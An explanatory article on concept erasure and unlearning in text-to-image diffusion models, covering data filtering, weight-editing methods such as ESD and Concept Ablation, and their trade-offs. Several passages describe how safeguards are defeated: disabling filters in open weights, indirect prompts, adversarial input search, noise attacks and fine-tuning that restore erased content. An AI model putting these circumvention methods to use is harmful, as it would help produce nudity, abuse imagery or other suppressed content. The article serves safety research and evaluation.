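# Machine unlearning for safety in text-to-image models

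## How image models turn text into pictures, and what unlearning means here

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For text-to-image models, this mostly means concept erasure. A developer changes the model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content, such as nudity or graphic violence, and tries to keep everything else as good as it was. The unwanted content is called the target concept, and the things the model should still be able to draw are called the retained concepts.

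Developers train text-to-image models on pictures and captions from the web, far too many to check by eye, and the models learn from whatever they contain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists explicit content, artists' styles and private imagery among the things a model can reproduce as a result. A developer's options for dealing with this depend on how the model works.

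### From noise to a picture

Most recent text-to-image models are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture and adjusts a neural network until the network can estimate the noise that was added. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and these two steps repeat dozens or hundreds of times until a picture remains.

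Doing this on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training of the strongest such models at 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor of the time. Their method first compresses the picture with an autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder turns the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and the model adds and removes noise there. The decoder then turns the finished latent into the visible picture in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, the model family that most erasure studies use, follows this design.

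The prompt first goes through a text encoder. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match captions with images. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a list of numbers called an embedding.

The noise-predicting network does the drawing. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, an architecture that processes the latent at several resolutions, from coarse to fine. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many pictures and many amounts of noise:

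‖ε − e(x, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, x is the noisy latent, t indicates the noise level, c is the encoded prompt, and e is the network's estimate of the noise. The formula has no term for nudity, violence or any other concept. The network learns what things look like because that helps it estimate the noise.

Text and picture meet in layers called cross-attention. For every location in the latent, the layer computes a query, Q. For every token of the prompt it computes a key, K, and a value, V. It then combines them:

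softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax turns them into weights that add to one for each location. Each location then receives the tokens' values in proportion to those weights. With the prompt "a red car in the snow", the location where a car door is forming should draw heavily on "red" and "car" and very little on "snow". The model repeats this calculation in many layers at every round of noise removal.

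A model can lose the link between a word and a thing and still have most of what it needs to draw the thing. Cross-attention is an obvious place to remove a concept because it is where the prompt's words affect the picture, but the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other, also contribute to how the thing is drawn. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar car pictures made from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only where the prompt contained the word, while the self-attention layers contributed car features in both cases.

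### Guidance

A network trained like this follows the prompt only loosely. Nearly every system therefore adds guidance, a step that pushes the picture harder toward the text. The standard version comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network to do two jobs, by blanking out the condition at random for some of the training examples. (Their condition was a category label; text-to-image models put the prompt in its place.) The same network can then estimate the noise with the prompt or without it, and at each round the program combines the two:

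prediction = e(x) + s[e(x,c) − e(x)]

The first term, e(x), is the network's estimate of what to remove when it has no prompt and any plausible picture would do. The term e(x,c) is its estimate with the prompt c. The bracketed difference between them is the change that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale s sets how much of that change to apply.

At s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the two e(x) terms cancel, leaving the plain estimate with the prompt. *Generative Models* (2026) says that above 1 the model also "actively shifts away" from the unguided estimate. For example, if the network gives 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then at s = 3 the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well above both. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)e(x,c) − w·e(x), where w = s − 1.

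A higher s makes the pictures match the prompt better but also makes them less varied. It also affects tests for unwanted content, because the same model with the same prompts can behave differently at another value of s, so results at different settings are hard to compare. The term in brackets isolates what a prompt contributes. Reversing its sign pushes the picture away from a concept, and several erasure methods rely on this idea.

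Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models (*ResDiT*, 2025). Both are rectified-flow models. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, connect each training picture x₀ to a noise sample ε by a straight line, (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and train the network to predict the velocity along that line, ε − x₀, where older models predict the noise. A perfectly straight path would need only one step, but in practice a picture takes 50 to 250 guided evaluations of the network, according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), unless the developer shortens the process by further training. For the open version of that model, the German company Black Forest Labs used guidance distillation, which trains a network to give the guided prediction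 directly, so the program no longer has to compute two estimates and subtract. Picture and text tokens now pass through attention together, and the text component has grown. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), whose open version has 32 billion parameters, couples a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model to the image transformer. An erasure method that edits a U-Net's cross-attention layers has no directly equivalent layers to edit in such a system. Kim and Qi say more generally that methods for one architecture need changing or redesigning for another.

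### Two meanings of unlearning

The word "unlearning" came to image models from research on data privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and many researchers took this to cover models trained on the data. Discarding a whole model because one person objects would be extreme, so they looked for ways to remove only that person's influence.

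The clear standard of success for this task is a new model trained from scratch without the person's examples, since the deleted data cannot have affected it. A method that needs less computation succeeds to the extent that its result resembles that retrained model, and some methods come with a proof, under stated assumptions, that it does. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call this task targeted removal and distinguish it from targeted suppression, which aims to keep certain content out of the output. Most work on generative models aims at suppression, which in their view arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and is more like alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers want.

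Concept erasure is a form of suppression. From the start, Gandikota and colleagues distinguished it from methods for deleting training data. Those methods assume a known set of examples, whereas a model may have learned nudity "from a large and unknown subset of the training data". *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), makes the same distinction.

The retraining standard compares an unlearned model with one trained again without any pictures of the target concept. Bogen and colleagues explain that this fails for text-to-image models, partly because someone has to decide which pictures count. For Spiderman, the copyrighted images clearly do, but it is less clear whether people in Halloween costumes do. A narrow selection leaves the concept in place, while a broad one (all comic books, all spiders, everything red and blue) removes much that nobody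 meant to remove.

The other reason is that models generalise. The text-to-image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because the training data included holiday snapshots of the kind people take at Disney World. Stable Diffusion 2.0 similarly still produces nudity, although its developers filtered explicit images out of the training data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 pictures from the new model and 796 from the older version 1.4. The new model therefore produced about half as many flagged pictures as the old one, even though by the retraining standard it ought to be the benchmark for success.

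This makes claims of suppression hard to check. A claim of removal can, at least in principle, be checked against a model retrained without the data, though the comparison is expensive and noisy. Bogen and colleagues point out that two training runs on identical data can produce models with noticeably different outputs. A claim of suppression means that a model will not produce some kind of picture, whatever the prompt, starting noise or settings, and nobody can test every combination. Researchers instead run a list of prompts and count how often the concept appears, so the result depends on the prompts, the number of pictures for each and the detector they choose. A low count may mean that the concept has gone, but it may also mean that the prompts were too easy, or that the model has lost only the connection between certain words and a picture it can still make. Researchers who find the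 usual counts too weak have to devise their own criterion. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), for example, tests whether a likely starting noise still leads to a good picture of the erased concept.

Outsiders often cannot build a better comparison. The European Open Source AI Index found neither training code nor training data for the open version of FLUX.2, so nobody outside the company could retrain it with the pictures in question left out, even if they had the money.

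Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method removes concepts from a model "permanently". Their evidence on nudity came from running a detector over generated pictures, which is evidence only of suppression under the test's conditions. Readers who know unlearning as data deletion will take "removed" as a stronger claim than such a test can support.

Suppression can still be a reasonable goal. Bogen and colleagues suspect it is often what interested parties care about, and that seems right for most safety purposes. People who worry about fake nude pictures of themselves want the pictures not to exist, and they care about the model's parameters only as a means to that end. But when the training data contains illegal material, Bogen and colleagues think removal may be necessary in its own right, though still not sufficient.

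### Why filters are not enough

A developer who only wants to stop certain pictures from reaching anyone could leave the model unchanged and add a filter. An input filter blocks prompts, and an output filter inspects finished pictures and withholds some. Filtering leaves the model's retained concepts untouched, and whoever runs the service can improve the filters at any time.

A company can also make filters compulsory on its own servers. According to the model card for FLUX.1 Kontext, in the copy that NVIDIA hosts, the paid service has filters against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that developers who build on the service cannot adjust or remove.

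An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, and the filter is part of the download. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but Gandikota and colleagues noted that it was "easy to disable" because the code and weights were public. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) observes that filtering leaves the model's internal knowledge unchanged, so once the filter is disabled, the model works as if it had never had one.

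A developer can require the filter by contract. The licence terms in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* model card require users to run filters or review pictures by hand. The smallest models in the same family have a much freer licence, and their card, as reposted by FriendliAI, only encourages these checks. Such terms should work on identifiable businesses but are unlikely to stop someone who downloads the model intending to break them.

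Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how little control a developer has over an open-weight model after release. Anyone can modify the model and run it without oversight, sometimes on a home computer. If someone finds a weakness, the company cannot recall the copies, so any protection meant to stay with the model must be built into its weights before release. The company filters its training data, then fine-tunes the finished model, giving it several shorter rounds of further training to suppress certain concepts. It also asks for filters on top of the model.

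Changing the weights has drawbacks that a filter does not. It can damage concepts the model should keep, and it makes the unwanted picture less likely without ruling it out. But it is harder to undo than a filter that can be removed by deleting a line of code, and how much harder depends on who is trying.

### Three users

A claim that a model "cannot" produce something is incomplete without a description of who might try. Most such claims by researchers and companies fall into three cases, which differ in how much of the system that person controls.

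The prompt user is an ordinary customer of a website, who can only type prompts and perhaps upload a picture for editing. The company sets the guidance scale, runs the filters and can block accounts. The user can still word requests indirectly, for example by describing a thing without naming it, so a fair test has to include indirect prompts as well as blunt ones. Filters and changes to the model can both prevent unsafe images here, and a test of the whole service gives little evidence of which one did.

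The weight holder has downloaded the model and can choose not to run its filters, so they no longer count as protection. The weight holder also sets the guidance scale and the starting noise, and can use the parameters to compute how the output responds to small changes in the input. This allows a systematic search for inputs that bring a concept back, including ones that no one would ever type. Kim and Qi sort attacks on erased models by the attacker's access to the internals. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their erasure resists even the weight holder, writing that it "cannot be easily circumvented, even by users who have access to the parameters". That claim is far stronger than one about typed prompts and needs different evidence.

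Someone who trains the model further changes its weights again. A LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, can specialise a model with little computation. Some people train to restore the target concept. Others may want a new drawing style and bring the concept back unintentionally, which researchers call resurgence. Bogen and colleagues cite a case in language models where further training on harmless, unrelated material restored dangerous biological knowledge that an unlearning method had suppressed.

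A prompt that defeats the model itself will work just as well for someone who has the weights, but a model that resists prompts may still fail against someone who retrains it. Published tests do not always cover the attacks available to the people who will use the model. Black Forest Labs reports testing FLUX.2 and rival models with nearly 4,000 prompts, some with pictures attached, even though anyone can download and retrain these models. The company acknowledges that the test "could not directly measure" resistance to fine-tuning or LoRA adapters. It expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models, but offers no measurement to support that expectation.

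## Deciding what to remove and at which stage

A developer who wants to erase a concept first has to define it. That means choosing the target concept, the anchor concept (the harmless content that the model will produce instead) and the retained concepts, and deciding which users the removal has to withstand. In methods that retrain the model, the three concepts go straight into the training objective. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give its general form as a sum of two terms:

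‖e′(x, t, target) − e(x, t, anchor)‖² + ‖e′(x, t, retained) − e(x, t, retained)‖²

Here e is the original network's noise estimate and e′ is the edited network's. Minimising the first term trains the edited network to treat a prompt for the target as the original would treat a prompt for the anchor. Kim and Qi give the example of "Van Gogh" as the target and "artist" as the anchor. The second term penalises changes to how the network handles the retained concepts. The formula covers only what the developer includes, so a wording of the target that is missing from the first term may still produce it after editing, and a harmless concept missing from the second term has no explicit protection.

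The developer also has to decide how broadly to remove a concept. Gandikota and colleagues wanted to remove an artist's style only when the prompt names the artist, so that the model could still produce similar styles. They wanted to remove nudity even when the prompt does not mention it, and they retrained different layers for each.

Gaps in these definitions matter most when the developer releases the weights, because the developer can then no longer rely on a filter to block what the erasure misses.

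### Why a keyword is a poor definition

Most erasure methods define the target by a word or short phrase, such as "nudity" or a person's name. The developer trains the model to respond differently to that phrase's embedding. But people can ask for the same thing in many other ways, each with its own embedding.

Pham and colleagues tested how much a prompt's embedding can change and still produce the same concept. They added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a church, gave it to an ordinary Stable Diffusion model and ran an image classifier on the results. "Church" was among the classifier's top five guesses for every image without noise, for 91% of images at a noise ratio of 0.3, and for 54% at 0.5. For a cassette player, the figures were 97%, 74% and 37%. A wide region around the keyword therefore leads to the same concept, and a method that corrects the model's response at one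 point may leave the surrounding region unchanged. Because the model was unedited, the experiment did not measure how much of the region any particular method misses.

A keyword also gives the model poor information about what to keep. A prompt with only Barack Obama's name tends to produce a suit and an American flag as well. If training pushes the whole picture toward the anchor, it suppresses the suit and the flag too.

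Training on many prompts for the target erased it more reliably but did more damage to other objects. When Pham and colleagues removed five kinds of object with the method of Gandikota and colleagues, extra prompts raised the erasure success rate from 89% to 99% but lowered the success rate for preserving other objects from 47% to 35%. Their own solution puts the same context on both sides of the first term. The model learns to turn "Henry Cavill waving" into the anchor, also waving, so the two prompts differ only in the person. This gave 95% erasure and 73% preservation.

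The technique helped most of the methods tested, winning 37 of 50 comparisons, tying 6 and losing 7. For nudity, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 377 after Gandikota and colleagues' erasure, and 212 when the technique was added to that erasure. One method that edits weights directly became worse at erasing the video game character Mario. A language model writes the contexts, which are added to the keyword, so the definition is broader but still starts from a word. Even so, in a test on one method, the benefit extended to prompts that described Mario without naming him.

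### Harmless concepts that combine into harm

Better wording does not help when concepts are harmful only in combination. A picture of a syringe or of white powder is harmless, but a picture of both suggests drug use. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from 51 such pairs. A language model proposed candidate pairs while playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts chose which to keep. The researchers then generated about 100,000 prompts, cut them to about 20,000 with automatic checks and had three annotators inspect the resulting pictures. About 5,900 of the prompts contain a harmful pair. Most of the others contain only one of the concepts, to check that a model can draw it.

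Among the 13 models tested, FLUX.1 drew both concepts for 99% of the harmful pairs and produced a harmless picture only 1.6% of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a harmless picture 59% of the time, but mostly because it failed to follow the prompt. It drew both concepts in only 49% of cases, and 15% of those pictures were harmless, compared with 0.9% for FLUX.1.

Filters also did badly. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, which looks for explicit images, caught none of the harmful combinations. A prompt filter and an image filter used together gave the best result, catching 92%. However, the published accuracy and precision imply that they also flagged about a third of the safe pictures, which would make them hard to use on a real service. Training a detector on the harmful combinations raised its detection rate from 21% to 91% on new pictures of the same combinations, but only to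 68% on combinations it had not seen.

Neither concept in such a pair is a good target for erasure. A developer who erases syringes, for example, also loses every picture of a vaccination. Zhang and colleagues tried nine methods on the model SDXL with ten of the pairs. The unedited model avoided a harmful picture 23% of the time. The best method raised this to 45%, but the model's success at drawing unrelated concepts fell from 89% to 71%. Some of the pairs are debatable (milk with a banana counts as sexual innuendo), and the researchers judged which pictures were harmful with a classifier they had trained themselves. But whichever pairs are chosen, a developer who wants to stop harmful combinations needs to judge the whole request or the whole picture.

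### Filtering the training data

The earliest place to act is the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from a set of hundreds of millions. Staff wrote a description of each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier. To reduce false alarms, they then labelled images that the classifier had flagged. To find what it missed, they trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual images these versions tended to miss, and searched the full dataset for similar ones to label.

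The company set the final threshold to catch as many rule-breaking images as possible, even if that meant removing harmless ones. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more later, while it is "much harder to make the model forget". The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

To check the filter's effect, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, as intended. However, it also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered copy produced mostly men. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifier might also be biased.

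OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. A filter that removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs leaves two cats for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real data, the company trained a second classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered set, and used this weight:

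weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this second classifier weak so that it would respond to broad categories of picture. A stronger one might have just learned the filter's own rule. With the weights applied, the changes for both "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. The method cannot restore the pictures the filter removed. It gives more weight to the surviving pictures of women, which may be less varied than the originals.

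Filters with no safety purpose can have similar effects. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a common filter, which keeps pictures whose captions match them well, excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for things like graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. OpenAI could filter less because it runs the service itself, with checks on prompts and a classifier on finished pictures.

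Stability AI had no such control over Stable Diffusion 2, whose weights it released. It filtered the training data with a detector that estimates how likely each picture is to be unsafe, and set a strict threshold of 0.1. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that this "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the model card, gives the new threshold as 0.98 for most of the extra training. Stability AI wrote that the filter still removed adult content, but a threshold of 0.98 should remove only pictures that the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe.

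The strict filter had only about halved the number of flagged pictures, and its effect was easy to reverse. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that when users protested about the missing nudity, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that they could train it back in. He also said that no critic had explained why one published model should contain both adult content and images of children.

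### Pictures the model never saw

As Mostaque's remark suggests, filtering is limited because a model can combine things it learned separately. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with handwritten digits. The model was trained on the digits 0 to 4 only in thin strokes, and on 5 to 9 in both thin and thick strokes. It could then draw a thick 3, although its training data contained none. The same ability lets a model draw new scenes, both useful and harmful.

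Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested how much unsafe training images matter by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on datasets that differed mainly in how many such images they contained. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which provided some of the computing.) Each model made 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe content. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, a detector flagged 26.4% of the output. This fell to 20.6% with 1.2% unsafe training images and to 16.6% with none. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate was around 1% for every model, so the 16.6% from this stress test would be a poor estimate for ordinary use.

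The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were flagged when the dataset had eight million images and 26.2% when it had one million.

One explanation for the remaining 16.6% is that the filter had missed some unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues therefore removed every image that any of four detectors flagged and trained again, which lowered the figure only to 13.6%. Using real photographs instead of the main experiment's synthetic images raised it to 23.1%, and using a text encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered it to 9.6%. Having ruled out the simpler explanations, they conclude that the model probably composes unsafe pictures from safe parts. This argument by elimination is convincing, although they did not trace any picture back to its parts.

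How much filtering helps depends on the content. Changing the share of unsafe training images affected nudity and sexual content most, and hardly affected hate and self-harm. That makes sense if nudity has a specific look that a model must learn, while humiliation depends on how ordinary things relate. *Pristine Models* gives an even clearer example, in which a model trained only on the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, almost never drew the 869 other categories, such as garbage trucks.

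The problem is most serious for CSAM. Removing only the illegal images is not enough, so child-safety organisations recommend also keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Many companies have pledged to follow such advice. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this defence using a harmless stand-in for the illegal content. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce, and further training could restore a model's ability to produce it even after perfect filtering. Filtering also made it harder to generate ordinary pictures of playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited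 protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose a way to learn from the useful parts of unsafe images, such as the light, shadow and background in a picture of a gun. Their model has separate attention branches for unsafe content and for everything else, and a language model splits each caption between them. After training, the developer detaches the unsafe branch. In their ImageNet test, a U-Net built this way drew the categories labelled unsafe about 0% of the time, against 67% for a model trained normally on everything. Its picture quality score, where lower is better, was 8.35, compared with 10.72 for training on safe data alone and 7.92 for training on everything. Most of the "unsafe" categories were ordinary objects, so the test is weak evidence about violence or nudity. The developer also has to know the unwanted concepts before training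 begins, and Sundara Rajan and colleagues accept that concepts identified later still need unlearning.

### Comparing the stages

Changing the weights takes far less computation than filtering the data and retraining. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 training steps with one picture each. A developer can change the weights whenever a problem is found, but doing so may damage concepts the model is meant to keep. It can also fail to stop someone who has the weights. In one test by Pham and colleagues, an attack that adds noise made pictures look more like the erased celebrities after three of four keyword-based erasures. The attack was weaker when they defined the target more broadly.

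A developer can also steer the model while it generates an image, without changing its weights. In DALL·E 3, when a classifier flags an image as sexual, the system generates it again and uses the classifier to steer the result away from sexual content. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, since anyone who has the weights can skip this step.

The last stage is a filter on the finished picture. OpenAI improved its DALL·E 3 classifier from catching 74% of the sexual images in a set from early users to catching 94%. On a separate test set, false alarms fell from 22% to 10%. The first version caught 2% of 64 difficult pictures, many with a small offensive area, and the final version caught 78%. An output filter does not depend on the prompt's wording, so it is a useful backup for prompts that avoid forbidden words.

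Further training can unintentionally weaken earlier safety work. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on attractive, entirely safe pictures, the share of its output that was flagged rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Developers of open-weight models therefore have reason to apply safety measures at several stages, as Black Forest Labs does, and to test the version they release.

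| Stage | Cost | What it stops | Who defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Training from scratch; loss of harmless pictures; possible bias | Some content with a specific look, such as nudity; much less of what depends on context | The prompt user in some cases, by combining concepts; the weight holder in the same way; someone who trains the model further |
| Changing the weights | Little computation; possible damage to retained concepts | Direct requests for the target, and some indirect ones; few harmful combinations | The prompt user in some cases, with indirect wording; the weight holder, by searching for inputs; someone who trains the model further |
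| Steering generation | Extra computation for some or all pictures | Content that the developer has named or trained a classifier to recognise | The prompt user in some cases; the weight holder and someone who trains the model further, by leaving the step out |
| Filtering prompts and finished pictures | A check on every request; false alarms | Explicit words and images; few harmful combinations without many false alarms | The prompt user in some cases, with combinations; the weight holder and someone who trains the model further, by removing the filter |

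## Retraining the model away from a concept

The most direct way to change a model's weights is to train it further with an objective that discourages the target concept. The methods differ mainly in what they teach the model to do when a prompt includes the target. The model can learn to steer away from the target, draw a substitute concept (an "anchor"), or produce an incorrect image. Researchers developed the basic versions in 2023 and 2024. These now serve mostly as baselines, but newer methods still build on them.

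### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues called their 2023 method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs no collection of pictures, only a short description of the target, such as "nudity". The developer makes two copies of the network, freezes one and trains the other. Each training step goes like this:

1. The copy in training receives the target's prompt and removes part of the noise from a random start, which gives an unfinished picture x.
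2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in x twice, once with the prompt and once without it.
3. The program combines the two estimates into a training target.
4. It adjusts the copy in training so that its own estimate for the prompt moves closer to that training target.

The training target is:

e(x) − n[e(x,c) − e(x)]

Here e is the frozen original model, c is the prompt for the target concept, and n sets the strength of the erasure. ESD subtracts a multiple of the bracketed term, whereas the guidance formula adds a multiple of the same term.

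Suppose that for one number in the latent, the original network estimates 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 with "nudity". The prompt raises the estimate by 0.6, so with n = 1 the training target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Guidance widens the gap between the original and edited models. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. A perfectly trained copy gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3, if its estimate without a prompt is still 0.2. Guidance, which normally exaggerates whatever the prompt asks for, now exaggerates the avoidance. But the edited model still reacts strongly to the word, and learning to move away from a concept when prompted may not require losing the ability to draw it.

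The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted each picture to become less likely the more clearly it shows the concept:

P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)ⁿ

P(x) is the probability that the original model produces picture x, P′(x) is the same probability for the edited model, and P(c|x) is the probability that x counts as showing c. If the original model was equally likely to produce two pictures, one with a 90% chance of counting as nudity and one with a 1% chance, then at n = 1 the edited model should produce the second 90 times as often as the first. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) is proportional to P(x|c)/P(x). A network's noise estimate, with its sign reversed, indicates the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, so each probability can be replaced with a noise estimate to give the training target.

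In Gandikota and colleagues' nudity test, ESD with n = 1 cut the number of flagged pictures from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0. In a later test by Pham, Truong and colleagues, ESD removed only about half of the exposed body parts, so how much it removes depends considerably on the set-up.

A larger n erases more of the concept but also does more damage to unrelated images. At n = 1, ESD removed 83% of the nudity and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At n = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at n = 10 they were 92% and 34%. Raising n from 1 to 10 removed about half of the nudity that remained at n = 1, but made the drop in accuracy nearly five times as large.

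Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, while its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78% to 63%. Results varied widely between objects. Erasing French horns removed them almost completely but lowered accuracy on the other objects to 49%. After erasure, the classifier still recognised churches 54% of the time, and in some pictures the model had left out the crosses but kept the building.

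### Which layers to train

ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, traces of it also vanished from images in other artists' styles. ESD-x removed the style when the prompt named Van Gogh and mostly left other artists' styles unchanged.

ESD-x was tested on the styles of five modern artists, with 13 people as judges. The judges saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a sixth picture was by the same artist. The artists' own works scored only 3.85, so the judges found style hard to recognize. Imitations by the unedited model scored 3.21, slightly more than real works by similar artists (3.16). After ESD-x, the imitations scored 1.12.

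Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention, for removing nudity regardless of the prompt. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) argues that training those layers is unnecessary and suggests that the weak point is the training target. Methods that apply the same kind of subtraction as this target during generation also struggled to reduce nudity below a certain level. The paper presents its explanation about the target as speculation, but several later methods did replace the target.

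*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD for newer, rectified-flow models. This version applies the same subtraction to velocities, reduces attention to the target's tokens, and alternates between erasing the target and restoring unrelated concepts.

### Drawing something else instead

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) introduced Concept Ablation, which, unlike ESD, specifies what the model should draw in place of the target concept. The developer picks an anchor concept that is broader than the target or similar to it, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. The aim is for the edited model's pictures of Grumpy Cat to have the same distribution as the original model's pictures of cats.

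For a diffusion model, this comes down to matching noise estimates:

‖e′(x, anchor) − e′(x, target)‖

The program needs pictures only of the anchor concept, in this case cats. ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts about cats, and the original model generated 1,000 pictures from them. The researchers then made a second version of each prompt by replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat". In each training step, the program adds noise to a picture, uses the network to estimate that noise with each version of the prompt, and adjusts the network to move the Grumpy Cat estimate toward the cat estimate. It holds the cat estimate fixed during the step, which avoids keeping a second copy of the network in memory.

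If the original network's estimate for the anchor is 0.5, the training target is also 0.5, compared with −0.4 for ESD. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the edited model gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, exactly what the original would give for a cat, which it can already draw.

Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training on it can distort ordinary cats. To prevent this, Kumari and colleagues mixed in normal training on cat pictures with cat prompts. They also tried a simpler variant that pairs a Grumpy Cat prompt with a random cat picture and trains as usual, but it learned more slowly and did more harm to related concepts. When they changed only the text embedding, a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought the target back, a problem they fixed by training the cross-attention layers.

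Concept Ablation took about five minutes per concept. Kumari and colleagues tried it on particular characters, artists' styles and memorised training pictures, which all have an obvious anchor, unlike nudity and violence. Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), in *CoreUnlearn*, warn that a poorly chosen anchor can seriously harm the retained concepts. They also found that ESD erased objects slightly better than Concept Ablation, but that Concept Ablation did better once they added a term to keep the estimate for an empty prompt unchanged.

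### Getting the concept wrong

Gradient ascent is the crudest approach. Ordinary training lowers the error in the network's noise estimates, and gradient ascent does the reverse, raising the error on pictures of the target concept. The objective doesn't specify what the network should estimate instead, so any wrong estimate satisfies it.

Kumari and colleagues tried a restrained version of gradient ascent that stopped rewarding the error above a fixed level and penalised large changes to the weights. It still damaged neighbouring concepts. When they removed the robot R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, another robot from the films, BB-8, changed more than it did under Concept Ablation. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a small model that draws ten kinds of object. Gradient ascent removed aeroplanes but also ruined cars, birds and horses. Training the model on everything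 except aeroplanes left it still able to draw them.

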